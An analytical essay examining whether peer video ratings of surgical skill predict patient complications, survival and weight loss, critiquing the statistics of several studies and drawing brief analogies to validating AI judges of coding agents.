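A study published in 2020 tested the link on such an operation. Seventeen surgeons from 11 Illinois hospitals each submitted a video of a laparoscopic right hemicolectomy, in which the surgeon removes the right side of the large bowel through small cuts. The researchers deliberately let each surgeon choose the approach. The participants first watched a sample video with suggested scores. At least ten peers and two experts in video assessment then scored each submitted video. Average scores ranged from 2.8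 to 4.6.

After risk adjustment, 20.6% of colectomy patients whose surgeons were rated in the bottom quarter for skill had a complication, compared with 15.5% of those whose surgeons were in the top quarter. Reoperation rates were 7.2% and 4.7%, and rates of death or serious complications were 21.4% and 15.9%. Each extra point in a surgeon's skill rating was associated with a complication rate 3.1 percentage points lower. The researchers found no clear link between skill ratings and deaths alone, or between skill ratings and surgical-site infections, which the hospitals were running a separate programme to reduce.

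The ratings accounted for about 26% of the variation in complication rates. This figure, R squared, is easy to misread because it describes variation between surgeons' average rates. Variation between patients is far larger. The surgeons' adjusted rates averaged 18.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points:

variance between surgeons = 0.032² ≈ 0.001

variance between patients = 0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 0.148

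Differences between surgeons therefore make up about 0.7% of the variation in whether a patient has a complication, and the ratings account for about a quarter of that, or 0.2% of the total. A surgeon's rating barely predicts which patients will have complications. It could still matter when choosing a surgeon, because surgeons rated in the bottom quarter have one extra complication in every twenty patients compared with those in the top quarter.

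The outcomes came from operations between January 2014 and June 2016, and the scoring began in September 2016, so the ratings correlated with results that had already happened. Nobody has shown with these data that a surgeon's score predicts future complications.

### Complications that skill should not affect

The Illinois researchers also tested whether the ratings reflected something other than skill. Before the analysis, they defined one group of outcomes that technical skill should affect, such as bleeding, reoperation and a burst wound, and another that it should not, such as heart attack and stroke. Epidemiologists call the second group negative control outcomes.

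| Outcomes after colectomy | Change per point of skill (95% confidence interval) | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-related | −3.9 percentage points (−7.5 to −0.3) | 0.201 |
| Skill-unrelated | −1.4 percentage points (−5.4 to 2.6) | 0.034 |

The ratings mostly predicted outcomes related to surgical skill, such as reoperations, rather than outcomes such as heart attacks. If the highly rated surgeons simply had healthier patients or worked in hospitals with better nursing, the ratings should have predicted both. This comparison is the best feature of the study, and other researchers could easily copy it, since registries usually record both kinds of outcome.

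The same check would work for an AI judge. A score for how carefully a coding agent tests its changes should predict bugs in the finished program but not failures caused by a server outage. If it predicts both, the judge may be rewarding something else, such as short tasks, which leave less time for an outage.

With 17 surgeons, however, the control is only suggestive. The two confidence intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference between the slopes. The skill-unrelated group also included sepsis, which can follow a leak from badly joined bowel, so a stricter list might have produced a clearer contrast. The Michigan study had no such control, and its results for lung complications suggest it might not have passed one.

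### Four surgeons and 26 colectomies

The Illinois study's bottom quarter consisted of four surgeons, who had done only 26 of the 1,120 colectomies between them. The five surgeons in the top quarter had done 642. A complication rate from six or seven patients means very little, so the researchers used shrinkage, a statistical adjustment that pulls each surgeon's rate towards an average. The fewer patients a surgeon has, the stronger the pull. In its simplest form:

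estimated rate = w × surgeon's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the surgeon's number of patients, and k is the number at which the surgeon's own record and the average get equal weight. If surgeons' true rates vary around 18% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, k is about 59. A surgeon's own record would then get 9% of the weight in the estimate after six colectomies and 68% after 128, the mean in the top quarter.

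If the model had used only colectomies, this would have kept the bottom four surgeons' estimated complication rate close to average unless their few patients had done very badly. Yet the estimate was well above average, probably because the model also used their other operations. The researchers say they fitted it to all 43,841 procedures in the Illinois registry. In each skill group, the complication rate after colectomy is about 2.2 times the rate for all procedures, and the two sets of rates have almost identical correlations with skill, so they look like the same estimates on different scales.

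If so, the bottom group's results rest on 505 operations of all kinds, which is much better than 26. But this would weaken the study's conclusion that a rating of one colectomy also predicts how patients fare after the surgeon's other operations, because both results would come from the same estimates and so couldn't confirm each other.

The researchers also addressed the study's small size and its reliance on volunteers. The number of surgeons depended on how many joined a coaching programme, and the researchers argued that finding a significant link in such a small group suggests it is robust. This defence is weak because only a large estimate reaches significance in a small study, so the significant estimates tend to be too large. They also noted that volunteers might be unusually good surgeons or poorer ones looking for help, and said that a larger sample would be needed to find out.

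In five of the 17 videos, the participating surgeon wasn't the main operator, because trainees often do part of the work. The researchers replied that a trainee's contribution would only add noise to the surgeon's score, and that they had found the link between scores and patient outcomes despite that noise.

### Cancer survival and kidney surgery

Stenger (2020), in *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer*, describes a follow-up study in which Brajcich and colleagues used ratings from the same Illinois programme and tracked 609 colon cancer patients of 15 surgeons. Five-year survival was 79% for patients of the top-rated third of surgeons, 55% for the middle third and 60% for the bottom third. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the top group's patients died at 0.31 times the rate of the bottom group's (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.54).

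That seems too large an effect for surgical technique alone. Fatal complications don't explain it, because the gap remained when the researchers excluded deaths within 90 days. More thorough cancer removal may not explain it either, because the number of lymph nodes examined, a common measure of thoroughness, did not differ significantly between the groups after adjustment. Brajcich and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect how many operations surgeons do or how closely they follow treatment guidelines. According to the American College of Surgeons' *Colon cancer surgery performed by highly skilled surgeons improves long-term survival* (2020), the five top-rated surgeons had more than twice the caseload of the others. The data don't establish the causal claim in that title.

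Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, studied an operation in which the surgeon cuts a tumour out of a kidney and leaves the rest in place. They divided videos from Michigan surgeons into 127 clips, each showing one of six steps. At least three surgeons scored each clip. The researchers then compared the average scores of ten surgeons with results from 569 patients:

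| Outcome | Change per point of skill, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue | −8.2 |
| Hospital stay over three days | −6.8 |
| Readmission within 30 days | −5.7 |
| Emergency visit within 30 days | −3.9 |
| Blood loss over 500 mL | −2.6 |
| Kidney without blood flow for over 30 minutes | +9.4 |

The last result is the opposite of what one would expect from better surgeons, since surgeons try to clamp the kidney's blood supply as briefly as possible. Wang and colleagues suggest that the better surgeons get harder cases. They had adjusted for the tumour's size and position, but the score for its complexity was missing for 181 patients. Patients also had worse outcomes when surgeons scored higher on the first step, exposing the kidney.

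The reported precision is hard to believe. For cancer at the edge of the tissue, the confidence interval runs from −9.2 to −7.2. If each of the ten surgeons were one data point, an interval that narrow would require the points to lie almost exactly on a straight line. The calculation more likely treated all 569 patients as independent, even though they shared ten surgeons, so the true uncertainty is probably much larger.

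### What the systematic reviews found

Balvardi, Kammili and colleagues (2022) reviewed 11 observational studies in *The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes*. Better performance was associated with fewer complications in six of the seven studies that measured them, fewer reoperations in three of four, and fewer readmissions in one of four. Results beyond 30 days were mixed. Balvardi and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high in five of the eight studies of short-term outcomes.

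*Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from up to seven studies. It estimated that the odds of a complication of any kind were a little over a third as high with high-skill surgeons as with low-skill surgeons (odds ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66). The Michigan gastric bypass study dominates the pooled results. Caresyntax, a surgical video company, paid for the review and employed its first author. Another author, Jonah Stulberg, had led the Illinois colectomy study.

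Grüter and colleagues pooled studies including one by Mackenzie and colleagues (2015), which covered 85 surgeons in England's training programme for keyhole bowel surgery. Grüter and colleagues report complication rates of 8.7% for surgeons whose videos passed and 25% for those whose videos failed. The study is useful because its ratings led to a pass or fail verdict, as they would in certification.

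The pooled odds ratios for particular complications show the same odd pattern as the Michigan data. The association was strongest for medical complications (0.23), weaker for bleeding (0.66), and not statistically significant for leaks, which depend directly on how well the surgeon sews. If technique were the whole explanation, one would expect the opposite. This is weak evidence, though, because different studies contributed to each figure and leaks are rare.

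Surgical robots can also record the surgeon's movements automatically. The nine studies in *Association between objective performance indicators and patient outcomes in robotic surgery* (2025) linked such measurements to outcomes including blood loss, length of hospital stay and recovery of continence. These measurements don't depend on a rater's judgment, but surgeons who move efficiently may still differ from other surgeons in experience or caseload.

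### How case volume could produce the link

In all of these comparisons between surgeons for which caseloads are available, the higher-rated surgeons also operated more. The top group in Michigan did three times as many gastric bypasses as the bottom group. In Illinois, surgeons in the top group averaged 128 colectomies in the registry data, while those in the bottom group averaged six or seven. In the kidney study, each extra point in skill rating was associated with 11 more operations a year.

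The number of operations a hospital or surgeon performs also predicts patient outcomes. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of gastric bypasses in Pennsylvania between 1999 and 2003. Patients' odds of dying were about twice as high at low- and medium-volume hospitals as at high-volume ones, and the surgeon's volume was also linked to mortality.

Surgeons who operate often may develop better technique through practice, and that technique may protect patients. If so, the ratings measure a skill that helps patients. But busy surgeons also tend to have practised teams, nurses who recognise problems early, and more experience of deciding who should have the operation. These could protect patients even if technique contributed nothing.

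The second explanation could produce a correlation as large as those in the studies. Suppose technique has no effect on complications, but volume correlates at 0.7 with ratings and at −0.7 with complication rates. If nothing else connects the two, ratings and complications will correlate at:

0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49

The correlation in the Illinois study was −0.54.

Surgeons with the same volume but different ratings are scarce when ratings rise with volume, which makes it hard to separate the effect of skill from that of volume. Adjusting for volume multiplies the standard error of the estimated skill effect by roughly 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between skill and volume. The standard error grows by about 40% when r is 0.7 and more than doubles when r is 0.9. That is too much imprecision for a study of ten or twenty surgeons. If practice protects patients by improving technique,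 adjusting for volume also removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

One older result suggests that high-volume surgeons have better outcomes partly because they are more skilled. *Surgeon volume does not predict outcomes* (2008) analysed a randomised trial of cancer surgery whose organisers had vetted each surgeon's technique. Among those surgeons, volume predicted neither complications nor five-year survival. We would expect this if low volume is harmful mainly because it leaves some surgeons with poor technique, and the vetting had excluded them.

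In the Michigan group's later studies, however, the same gastric bypass ratings did not predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy (*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*) or greater weight loss after a year (*Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*).

### From a surgeon's average to one operation

The Michigan and Illinois studies compared a rating of one operation by each surgeon with outcomes from many of that surgeon's other patients. They therefore support the claim that higher-rated surgeons tend to have fewer complications. They don't show that a surgeon's patients do better when their own operations look more skillful.

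One surgeon's operations might all score between 4 and 5 and have a 5% complication rate, while another's all score between 2 and 3 and have a 15% rate. Suppose also that neither surgeon's higher-scoring operations have fewer complications than their lower-scoring ones. Scores would still be linked to complications across the two surgeons, but someone who already knew who operated would learn nothing more about the risk of complications from the score. Similarly, an AI judge's average scores might rank two agents correctly even if its scores can't separate either agent's good runs from its bad ones. A company that wants to block bad runs therefore needs evidence about individual runs.

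A few surgical studies have rated individual operations and tracked the outcomes of the same patients. Zwart, van den Broek and colleagues (2025), in *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak*, scored the join between bile duct and bowel in 259 operations by nine Dutch surgeons, on a scale from 6 to 30. Bile leaked in 5.1% of the operations that scored above 21 and in 12.5% of the rest. The association remained after they adjusted for several features of the surgeon and the operation.

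However, only 18 patients had leaks, and the researchers chose the cutoff of 21 because it had the biggest effect, which exaggerates the difference. They report a P value of 0.013, but an ordinary chi-squared test on the same counts gives about 0.04, without adjusting for the choice of cutoff. The comparison also combines data from nine surgeons, so part of the gap may still reflect differences between surgeons.

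*Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a smaller study of 61 stomach cancer operations. Those that scored 29 or less out of 35 had 6.49 times the odds of a major complication. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 26.39, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

Rating each operation introduces its own confounder, because a difficult patient can cause both a low score and a bad outcome. Inflamed tissue, for example, tears easily, which makes the surgeon look rough, and heals badly. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording each case's difficulty before anyone scores the video.

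Studies of individual operations don't always find a link between skill scores and patient outcomes either. Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, found none in 164 complex robotic operations, but most of the scores fell within a point of 20 out of 25, which left little variation to correlate with outcomes.

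## Studies in which ratings did not predict patient outcomes

The best-documented cases of ratings failing to predict outcomes also come from Michigan. The state's registry kept collecting data after the 2013 gastric bypass study, so researchers could compare surgeons' ratings with other outcomes, which the ratings predicted much less well.

### A year after gastric bypass

*Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* uses the original ratings of 20 surgeons and follows 3,631 of their bypass patients for a year. The researchers measured how much excess weight (weight above what is healthy for their height) patients had lost and whether their obesity-related illnesses had gone away.

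| Result after one year | Top quarter of surgeons | Bottom quarter | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess weight lost | 67.2% | 68.5% | 0.86 |
| Sleep apnoea resolved | 62.6% | 62.0% | 0.77 |
| High blood pressure resolved | 47.1% | 45.4% | 0.73 |
| High blood fats resolved | 52.3% | 63.4% | 0.45 |
| Diabetes resolved | 72.8% | 78.8% | 0.01 |

The surgeons in both groups averaged 11 years in practice. Their patients lost almost the same amount of weight, and diabetes went away more often in patients of the lowest-rated surgeons.

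The evidence for the diabetes result is weak. The study covered seven outcomes, including functional status and patient satisfaction, and a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the P value by the number of tests, raises it from 0.01 to 0.07. The gap for blood fats was nearly twice as wide but far from significant, which is hard to explain unless surgeons' results varied much more for blood fats than for diabetes. Surgeons who operate a lot may also see more patients with long-standing diabetes, which is harder to reverse, but the study doesn't establish whether they do.

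The study of early complications covered 10,343 patients, nearly three times as many as the one-year study. If patients who regain weight tend to skip their one-year appointment, their absence could also hide a real difference between surgeons.

According to the University Record, the researchers think long-term results may depend more on factors "not yet measured among patients, hospitals or surgeons". They said skill might still affect patients' satisfaction.

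### Complications after sleeve gastrectomy

*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* tests whether 20 surgeons' ratings on gastric bypass predicted their patients' outcomes within 30 days of sleeve gastrectomy, which is less demanding because it doesn't involve the bowel. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the lowest-rated quarter. If the ratio between the bottom and top quarters' rates had been the same as after bypass, the bottom quarter's rate would have been about 16%. The ratings didn't correlate with reoperations, readmissions or emergency visits either.

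The raters may have watched the wrong operation, so Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) collected unedited sleeve videos from 25 surgeons and had other surgeons rate them blind in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*. The ratings ranged from 2.73 to 4.60, nearly as widely as for bypass. Their correlation with overall complication rates was 0.213 (P = 0.303).

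The correlation was positive, so higher-rated surgeons had, if anything, slightly more complications. With 25 surgeons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.56. That range includes a weak correlation in the expected direction, but not one as strong as the −0.54 that the Illinois researchers found after colectomy.

Some specific complications did differ between the top and bottom quarters:

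| Sleeve gastrectomy | Top quarter of surgeons | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reoperation | 0.24% | 0.92% |
| Bleeding | 0.85% | 1.27% |
| Obstruction | 0.13% | 0.30% |

Varban and colleagues report P values of 0.017 or less for all three complications, but these values are hard to reproduce. Grüter and colleagues list 3,607 patients for this study. Even if each group had half of them, the obstruction rates would correspond to about two patients in one group and five in the other, which gives a P value near 0.25. Either the complication rates come from a larger set of patients, or the test treated each surgeon's adjusted rate as if it were exact. The three complications were also among eleven 30-day outcomes.

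In their review, Grüter and colleagues count the sleeve study among eleven favourable results, although it found no overall correlation. The only unfavourable result they list is the one-year follow-up of bypass patients. Their list omits the study that compared bypass ratings with sleeve complications. Their count of eleven out of twelve therefore makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

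### What the ratings did track

The ratings were closely related to how fast surgeons worked, how often they operated and which techniques they chose. In the study by Varban and colleagues, surgeons rated in the top quarter averaged 59 minutes for a sleeve gastrectomy, and those in the bottom quarter averaged 82 minutes. Surgeons in the top quarter did 224 of these operations a year, compared with 73 in the bottom quarter.

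*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports that surgeons with top ratings for gastric bypass took 76 minutes to perform a sleeve gastrectomy, compared with 88 minutes for those with the lowest ratings. However, the top-rated surgeons' patients had no fewer complications after the sleeve operation.

The link between ratings and speed is partly circular, because "time and motion" is one of the items raters score. A surgeon who wastes no movements will usually finish sooner and score higher on that item. A higher caseload could also make surgeons both faster and better rated.

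The differences in technique are more surprising. The top and bottom quarters each had about six surgeons. In the top quarter, 83.3%, or about five surgeons, reinforced the staple line with strips of material (buttressing), and 83.3% passed a camera into the stomach during the operation. Nobody in the bottom quarter did either.

Buttressing is a choice that any competent surgeon could make tomorrow. In later research on 6,915 sleeve patients, reinforcing the staple line went with about two fewer cases of bleeding per thousand, and buttressing with about one more leak. If that estimate is right, buttressing alone could explain around two fifths of the gap in bleeding between the top and bottom quarters:

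0.833 × 2 = 1.7 per thousand, out of a gap of 4.2 per thousand

So even where higher-rated surgeons had better results, steadier hands may not have been the reason.

### Other operations

A fistula, a leak of digestive fluid from the join between the pancreas and the bowel, is a common danger in pancreatic surgery. *Video Grading of Pancreatic Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy* compares scores for 153 of these joins with the patients' outcomes. The fistula rates were 26.3%, 43.7%, 15.8% and 15.8%, from the lowest-scoring quarter of operations to the highest. The lowest-scoring quarter had fewer fistulas than the next quarter up, but with 38 or 39 patients in each group, chance could explain the difference.

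The study's main comparison is between a fistula rate of 43.6% for operations scored below 49 and 15.8% for those scored 49 or above. But the 77 operations scored below 49 make up the bottom two quarters, and they had 27 fistulas, a rate of 35%. The 43.6% appears to be the rate for the second-lowest quarter alone. The gap between 35% and 16% is still large and supports some link between sewing quality and leaks, but it doesn't support the idea that each extra point makes a patient safer. When the researchers analysed the two graders separately, only one grader's scores were significantly linked to fistulas, though the two correlations were similar and both were weak (−0.16 and −0.11).

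In the kidney study by Wang and colleagues, higher scores for individual steps were also unexpectedly linked to long clamping. Each extra point for sewing the kidney closed was associated with a 3.7 percentage point higher rate of long clamping. The reason may again be harder tumours, which the reviewers knew nothing about. Or reviewers may give high marks to careful sewing, which takes longer.

*Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery* reports mixed results from counting errors. Errors in the most severe class were associated with complications (P = 0.031), but several other error measures fell just short of significance, with P values from 0.061 to 0.096 for complications during the first hospital stay. These severe errors have major consequences by definition, so counting them partly means counting harm that has already happened. That may be why they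 predict complications better than a general impression of skill does.

### Were the complications too rare?

The rarity of reoperations partly explains the sleeve result. At the reported rates, a surgeon in the bottom quarter, with 73 sleeves a year, would reoperate about once every 18 months. A surgeon in the top quarter, with three times as many sleeves, would reoperate about once every 22 months. Ranking individual surgeons by their reoperations would therefore mostly reflect chance.

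Leaks are rarer still. If better technique halved the leak rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. When Varban and colleagues compared self-ratings with peer ratings, the 25 surgeons had a total of 24,186 sleeve patients.

A study can also miss a real correlation because it includes too few surgeons. If the true correlation between ratings and complication rates were −0.3, a study of 25 surgeons would fail to detect it about 70% of the time.

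An overall complication rate can also hide a real effect. Bleeding affected about 1% of sleeve patients, so the difference in bleeding between the top and bottom quarters changes the overall rate by less than half a percentage point. Ordinary variation in chest infections or blood clots could easily mask a change that small. Researchers who expect skill to affect bleeding and leaks would do better to specify those outcomes in advance, as the Illinois researchers did for colectomy.

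But rarity can't explain the lack of a difference at one year, because weight loss can be measured in every patient. Patients in both groups lost about two thirds of their excess weight.

The same problem arises when someone tests an AI judge on tasks that nearly every agent completes. With so few failures to predict, the judge's scores would look useless even if they were accurate.

### Early harm and late results

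Surgical skill might protect patients from harm caused by technical errors in the first weeks but make little difference afterwards, which fits the bypass data well. A poorly made join can leak within days, whereas weight a year later depends on the altered anatomy, appetite and what the patient eats. A surgeon who works awkwardly and takes an hour longer may still create the same small pouch as a more skilled one.

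Late results may depend more on decisions than on dexterity. In the research on 6,915 sleeve patients, acid reflux improved less among patients of surgeons who stapled more tightly around the tube that guides the size of the new stomach. A surgeon can operate fluently and still staple too tightly. The Michigan researchers did not assess technique in the one-year bypass study, which they acknowledge as a gap.

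Other studies don't fit this division between early and late outcomes. The sleeve ratings did not predict overall complications within 30 days, an outcome as early as those in the bypass results. In Illinois, patients of the highest-rated colon surgeons lived longer, which is a late outcome, although caseload may explain some of the difference.

*Outcome prediction in bariatric surgery through video-based assessment* (2023) covers 162 robotic sleeve gastrectomies by seven surgeons. Online reviewers scored the operations on GEARS, a rating scale for robotic surgery. The scores had no detectable link with serious complications in the first 30 days, but higher scores were associated with more weight loss at six and twelve months.

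But that weight-loss finding is weak. The correlation appeared only after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, body mass index and two measures of general health. Only 55 patients had weights at twelve months. Only nine had serious complications, none of them bleeding or a leak, so the study couldn't have tested early technical harm. The scores also barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.72 on a scale that goes up to 25. Scores were similarly bunched in Favazza and colleagues' null study of complex robotic operations.

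### Does a rating transfer to another operation?

*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* concludes that skill may be specific to a procedure, so surgeons need a separate assessment for each one. This is plausible, since a bypass requires joining stomach to bowel and a sleeve does not. But specificity does not fully explain why the ratings failed to predict outcomes, because ratings of the sleeve itself still showed no overall correlation with them. Only reoperations and a few rare complications differed by rating.

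The Illinois researchers, by contrast, found that a surgeon's rating on one colectomy predicted complications across all of the surgeon's operations, with a correlation of −0.54, the same as for colectomy alone. They suggested that such a link might be hard to find in obesity surgery because its complication rates are low, its surgeons have specialist training and work in accredited centres, and many of them do few other operations. Colectomy has more complications, and the general surgeons who perform it have very mixed training.

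The point about complication rates is sound, but the one about training is less convincing because peer ratings varied about as much among the obesity surgeons (2.6 to 4.8 for bypass) as among the colon surgeons (2.8 to 4.6). Raters might mean different things by a score of 3 in the two specialties, though, so the similar ranges don't guarantee that skill varied by a similar amount.

A bigger problem with the Illinois evidence is that the published results for "all procedures" include the colectomies. The researchers mention a separate analysis without them but don't show it. Colectomies made up 63% of the top group's operations and 5% of the bottom group's. The researchers adjusted for the type of procedure, but the top surgeons' results still come largely from the operation that the raters had watched. Because of this, and because both sets of complication rates probably come from the same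 statistical estimates, the evidence that the ratings transfer to other operations is weak.

The Michigan study of self-ratings also allows a comparison in the other direction, from sleeve ratings to bypass results. The surgeons who most overrated their own sleeve videos had low peer scores, and more of their bypass patients had leaks. Setting this beside the other results gives:

| Operation the raters watched | Results after bypass | Results after sleeve |
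|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Complications: 14.5% in the bottom quarter, 5.2% in the top | Complications: 5.5% in the bottom quarter, 5.7% in the top |
| Sleeve | Leaks: 0.65% for surgeons who overrated themselves, 0.27% for those at the other end | No overall correlation, but fewer reoperations in the top quarter |

The results seem to depend more on which operation the patients had than on which operation the raters watched. Ratings of either operation were somewhat related to complications after bypass, but neither predicted complications after sleeve gastrectomy well. That would make sense if general skill transfers between operations but matters mainly when the operation is hard. The evidence in the lower left of the table is the weakest because it covers one rare complication and groups surgeons by the ratio of self-rating to peer rating.

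The 2014 letter responding to Birkmeyer and colleagues warned that their bypass result might not hold for operations in which surgeons' techniques vary. Sleeve gastrectomy partly supports this explanation, since *Assessing variation in technique for sleeve gastrectomy* (2018) describes considerable variation in how surgeons perform it. Colectomy is evidence against it, because ratings predicted outcomes there even though surgeons used different approaches. The letter was right that the result might not hold everywhere, but variety of technique doesn't seem to determine where it fails.

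### Did the raters reward style?

None of these null results proves that raters reward style. If an operation is so safe that almost no patients have complications, whether their surgeon is rated 3 or 5, even perfectly accurate skill ratings would fail to predict complications. To show that raters reward style, researchers need evidence about what the raters respond to.

DuCoin (2025), in *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video*, summarises a study by Ballo and colleagues. Specialist surgeons watched videos of 25 robotic sleeve gastrectomies and predicted which patients would have a complication, as 13 of them did. The surgeons were right 47.3% of the time, whereas answering "complication" for every video would have been right 52% of the time. When they had to name the complication or say there would be none, they were right 28.6% of the time, compared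 with 25% for random guessing among the four possible answers.

The reviewers predicted more complications for surgeons with lower GEARS scores, but in these 25 cases those surgeons did not have more. The reviewers evidently took polished operating as a sign of safety. This result is the best available evidence for the style explanation, but it comes from only 25 videos, and the cause of a complication may not have been visible in any of them. For example, a patient can bleed after a good operation because of a blood-thinning drug, which no rater could detect from the video.

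Another project scored surgeons' technical choices in sleeve gastrectomy. At least ten peers reviewed each of 30 surgeons' videos and judged nine manoeuvres, such as how fully the surgeon freed the upper stomach and where the stapler went. The researchers scored each surgeon by the share of manoeuvres that were optimal. Surgeons in the top quarter had surgical complications in 1.54% of patients, compared with 2.75% in the bottom quarter.

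So peers saw something in sleeve videos that was related to complications, even though general skill ratings had no overall correlation with them. This suggests that the general ratings gave weight to things that didn't matter much for this operation. The two results aren't fully comparable, because this one covers only surgical complications, while the null correlation was for complications of every kind.

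Specific manoeuvres can also do harm. In the study of 6,915 patients, higher ratings for completely freeing the upper stomach were associated with less bleeding (1.0% versus 2.1%) but more leaks (0.16% versus 0.05%). A rater who approves of the manoeuvre gives it a higher mark, but whether it is better depends on how one weighs a common, usually treatable problem against a rare and dangerous one.

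Researchers could test the effect of style more directly, and with little effort, by showing some raters a video at normal speed and others the same video slightly faster, with the idle pauses cut. The surgeon's handling of tissue would be identical in both, so if the faster version scored higher for respect for tissue, the raters would be responding to appearance. To test an AI judge the same way, researchers could polish the notes that an agent writes between steps and leave its actions unchanged.

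## Trials that trained people towards better scores

A training trial can show what would happen if a surgeon's score went up, which comparing surgeons with one another can't. If a score measures something that protects patients, people who learn to score higher should get better results. If researchers assign the training at random, both groups should include surgeons who operate often and those who operate rarely, so caseload is unlikely to explain any difference in results.

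Training people towards better scores is a harder test of the score than a correlation, because the training has to raise the score and the higher score has to bring better results. Most trials have tested only whether training raises the score. A higher score can mislead if the teacher and the examiner use the same criteria, because students may learn what the examiner looks for without getting better at the operation.

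### Coaching surgeons

*Comprehensive Surgical Coaching Enhances Surgical Skill in the Operating Room* (Bonrath and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 20 residents on a keyhole surgery rotation to conventional training or coaching. The coaching consisted of performance analysis, debriefing, feedback and demonstrations of good practice. Reviewers who didn't know each resident's group then scored videos of that resident's first and last recorded operations.

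Eighteen residents finished, nine in each group. The coached residents had a median final score of 3.90 on a scale made for the procedure, compared with 3.60 for the others (P = 0.017). They also made a median of 10 technical errors, compared with 18 (P = 0.003). The difference in errors is more encouraging than the 0.3-point difference in scores. But going over their performance with a coach may also have taught residents what reviewers mark. With only 18 final operations, the trial was too small to show whether patients had fewer complications.

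Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested software-based coaching in *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026) summarise the trial in their review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*. Eighteen novice surgeons in China each performed five supervised gallbladder removals on patients. After each operation, the coached surgeons spent half an hour reviewing a report that the software had produced from the video, while the others studied on their own. The coached surgeons improved more on measures of performance and safety. The reports included a score for the "critical view of safety", the clear view of the anatomy that a surgeon should get before cutting anything. This score is more closely related to patient harm than a score for fluid movement, because the view helps surgeons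 avoid cutting the bile duct. But the coached surgeons saw the score after every operation, so they also knew what to aim for.

The Michigan obesity surgery registry provides the only evidence here on complications. *Association of a Statewide Surgical Coaching Program with Clinical Outcomes* (Greenberg, Byrnes and colleagues, 2021) studied a coaching programme that ran from October 2015 to February 2018. It used an interrupted time series, which compares each group's results after the programme began with what its earlier trend would predict. The study did not assign surgeons at random.

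| Group | Change in operating time, minutes (95% confidence interval) | Relative risk of complications (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | −14.0 (−22.3 to −5.7) | 0.91 (0.64 to 1.17) |
| Coaches | −1.0 (−4.5 to 2.4) | 0.99 (0.62 to 1.37) |
| Nonparticipants | −2.6 (−6.9 to 1.7) | 1.15 (0.83 to 1.47) |

Participants became faster, but their complication rate did not clearly change. The best estimate is a fall of 9%, with an interval from a fall of 36% to a rise of 17%. In the original gastric bypass study, the top quarter of surgeons had a complication rate 64% lower than the bottom quarter. The interval excludes a gain that large, but nobody would expect one from a few coaching sessions.

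The Illinois colectomy study offers a more realistic comparison. There, an extra point of skill went with a complication rate 3.1 percentage points lower, from an average of 18.0%:

relative risk for one extra point = (18.0 − 3.1) / 18.0 ≈ 0.83

If the same ratio applied to obesity surgery, the Michigan result could have come from a programme that raised every participant's skill by a full point. It could also have come from one that did nothing for patients.

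Complications drifted upwards among surgeons who stayed out of the programme, so participants should be compared with them. Dividing the participants' 0.91 by the non-participants' 1.15 gives a relative risk of about 0.79, with an approximate interval of 0.53 to 1.18 if the two groups are independent. That looks more hopeful, but the interval includes 1, and surgeons who volunteer for coaching may differ from those who don't. The difference in operating time remains in the same comparison, at about 11 minutes.

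The Michigan ratings had also tracked speed best, so coaching may have changed what raters notice most easily. The study can't confirm this, because Greenberg and colleagues measured outcomes and surgeons' opinions, not skill scores. Most surgeons liked the programme, and many described changes they had made to their practice. Bonrath and colleagues found higher scores but have no patient outcomes, so neither study has both.

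A trial that measured both scores and complications would have to be large. If coaching raised scores by half a point and the Illinois association between scores and complications were entirely causal, complications after colectomy would fall from 18.0% to about 16.5%. Researchers would need about 9,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more in practice because patients who share a surgeon tend to have similar results.

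### How the Virtual Operative Assistant chose what to teach

Researchers can run trials much faster on a simulator. A laboratory at McGill University in Montreal has run them using a virtual brain tumour. The student removes the tumour with an ultrasonic aspirator in the dominant hand and uses bipolar forceps in the other to hold tissue and stop bleeding. The simulator records the position of each instrument, the forces and the tissue removed.

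Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020), in *The Virtual Operative Assistant*, used these recordings to build a software tutor. They had 28 skilled people (neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents) and 22 novices perform the operation, and calculated 270 measures for each person. An algorithm then added and removed measures one at a time to find the set that best separated the two groups. It ended with four, which a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, combined into a weighted sum:

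score = constant − 1.49 × distance between instrument tips − 0.60 × maximum forceps force − 0.51 × rate of bleeding − 0.27 × forceps acceleration

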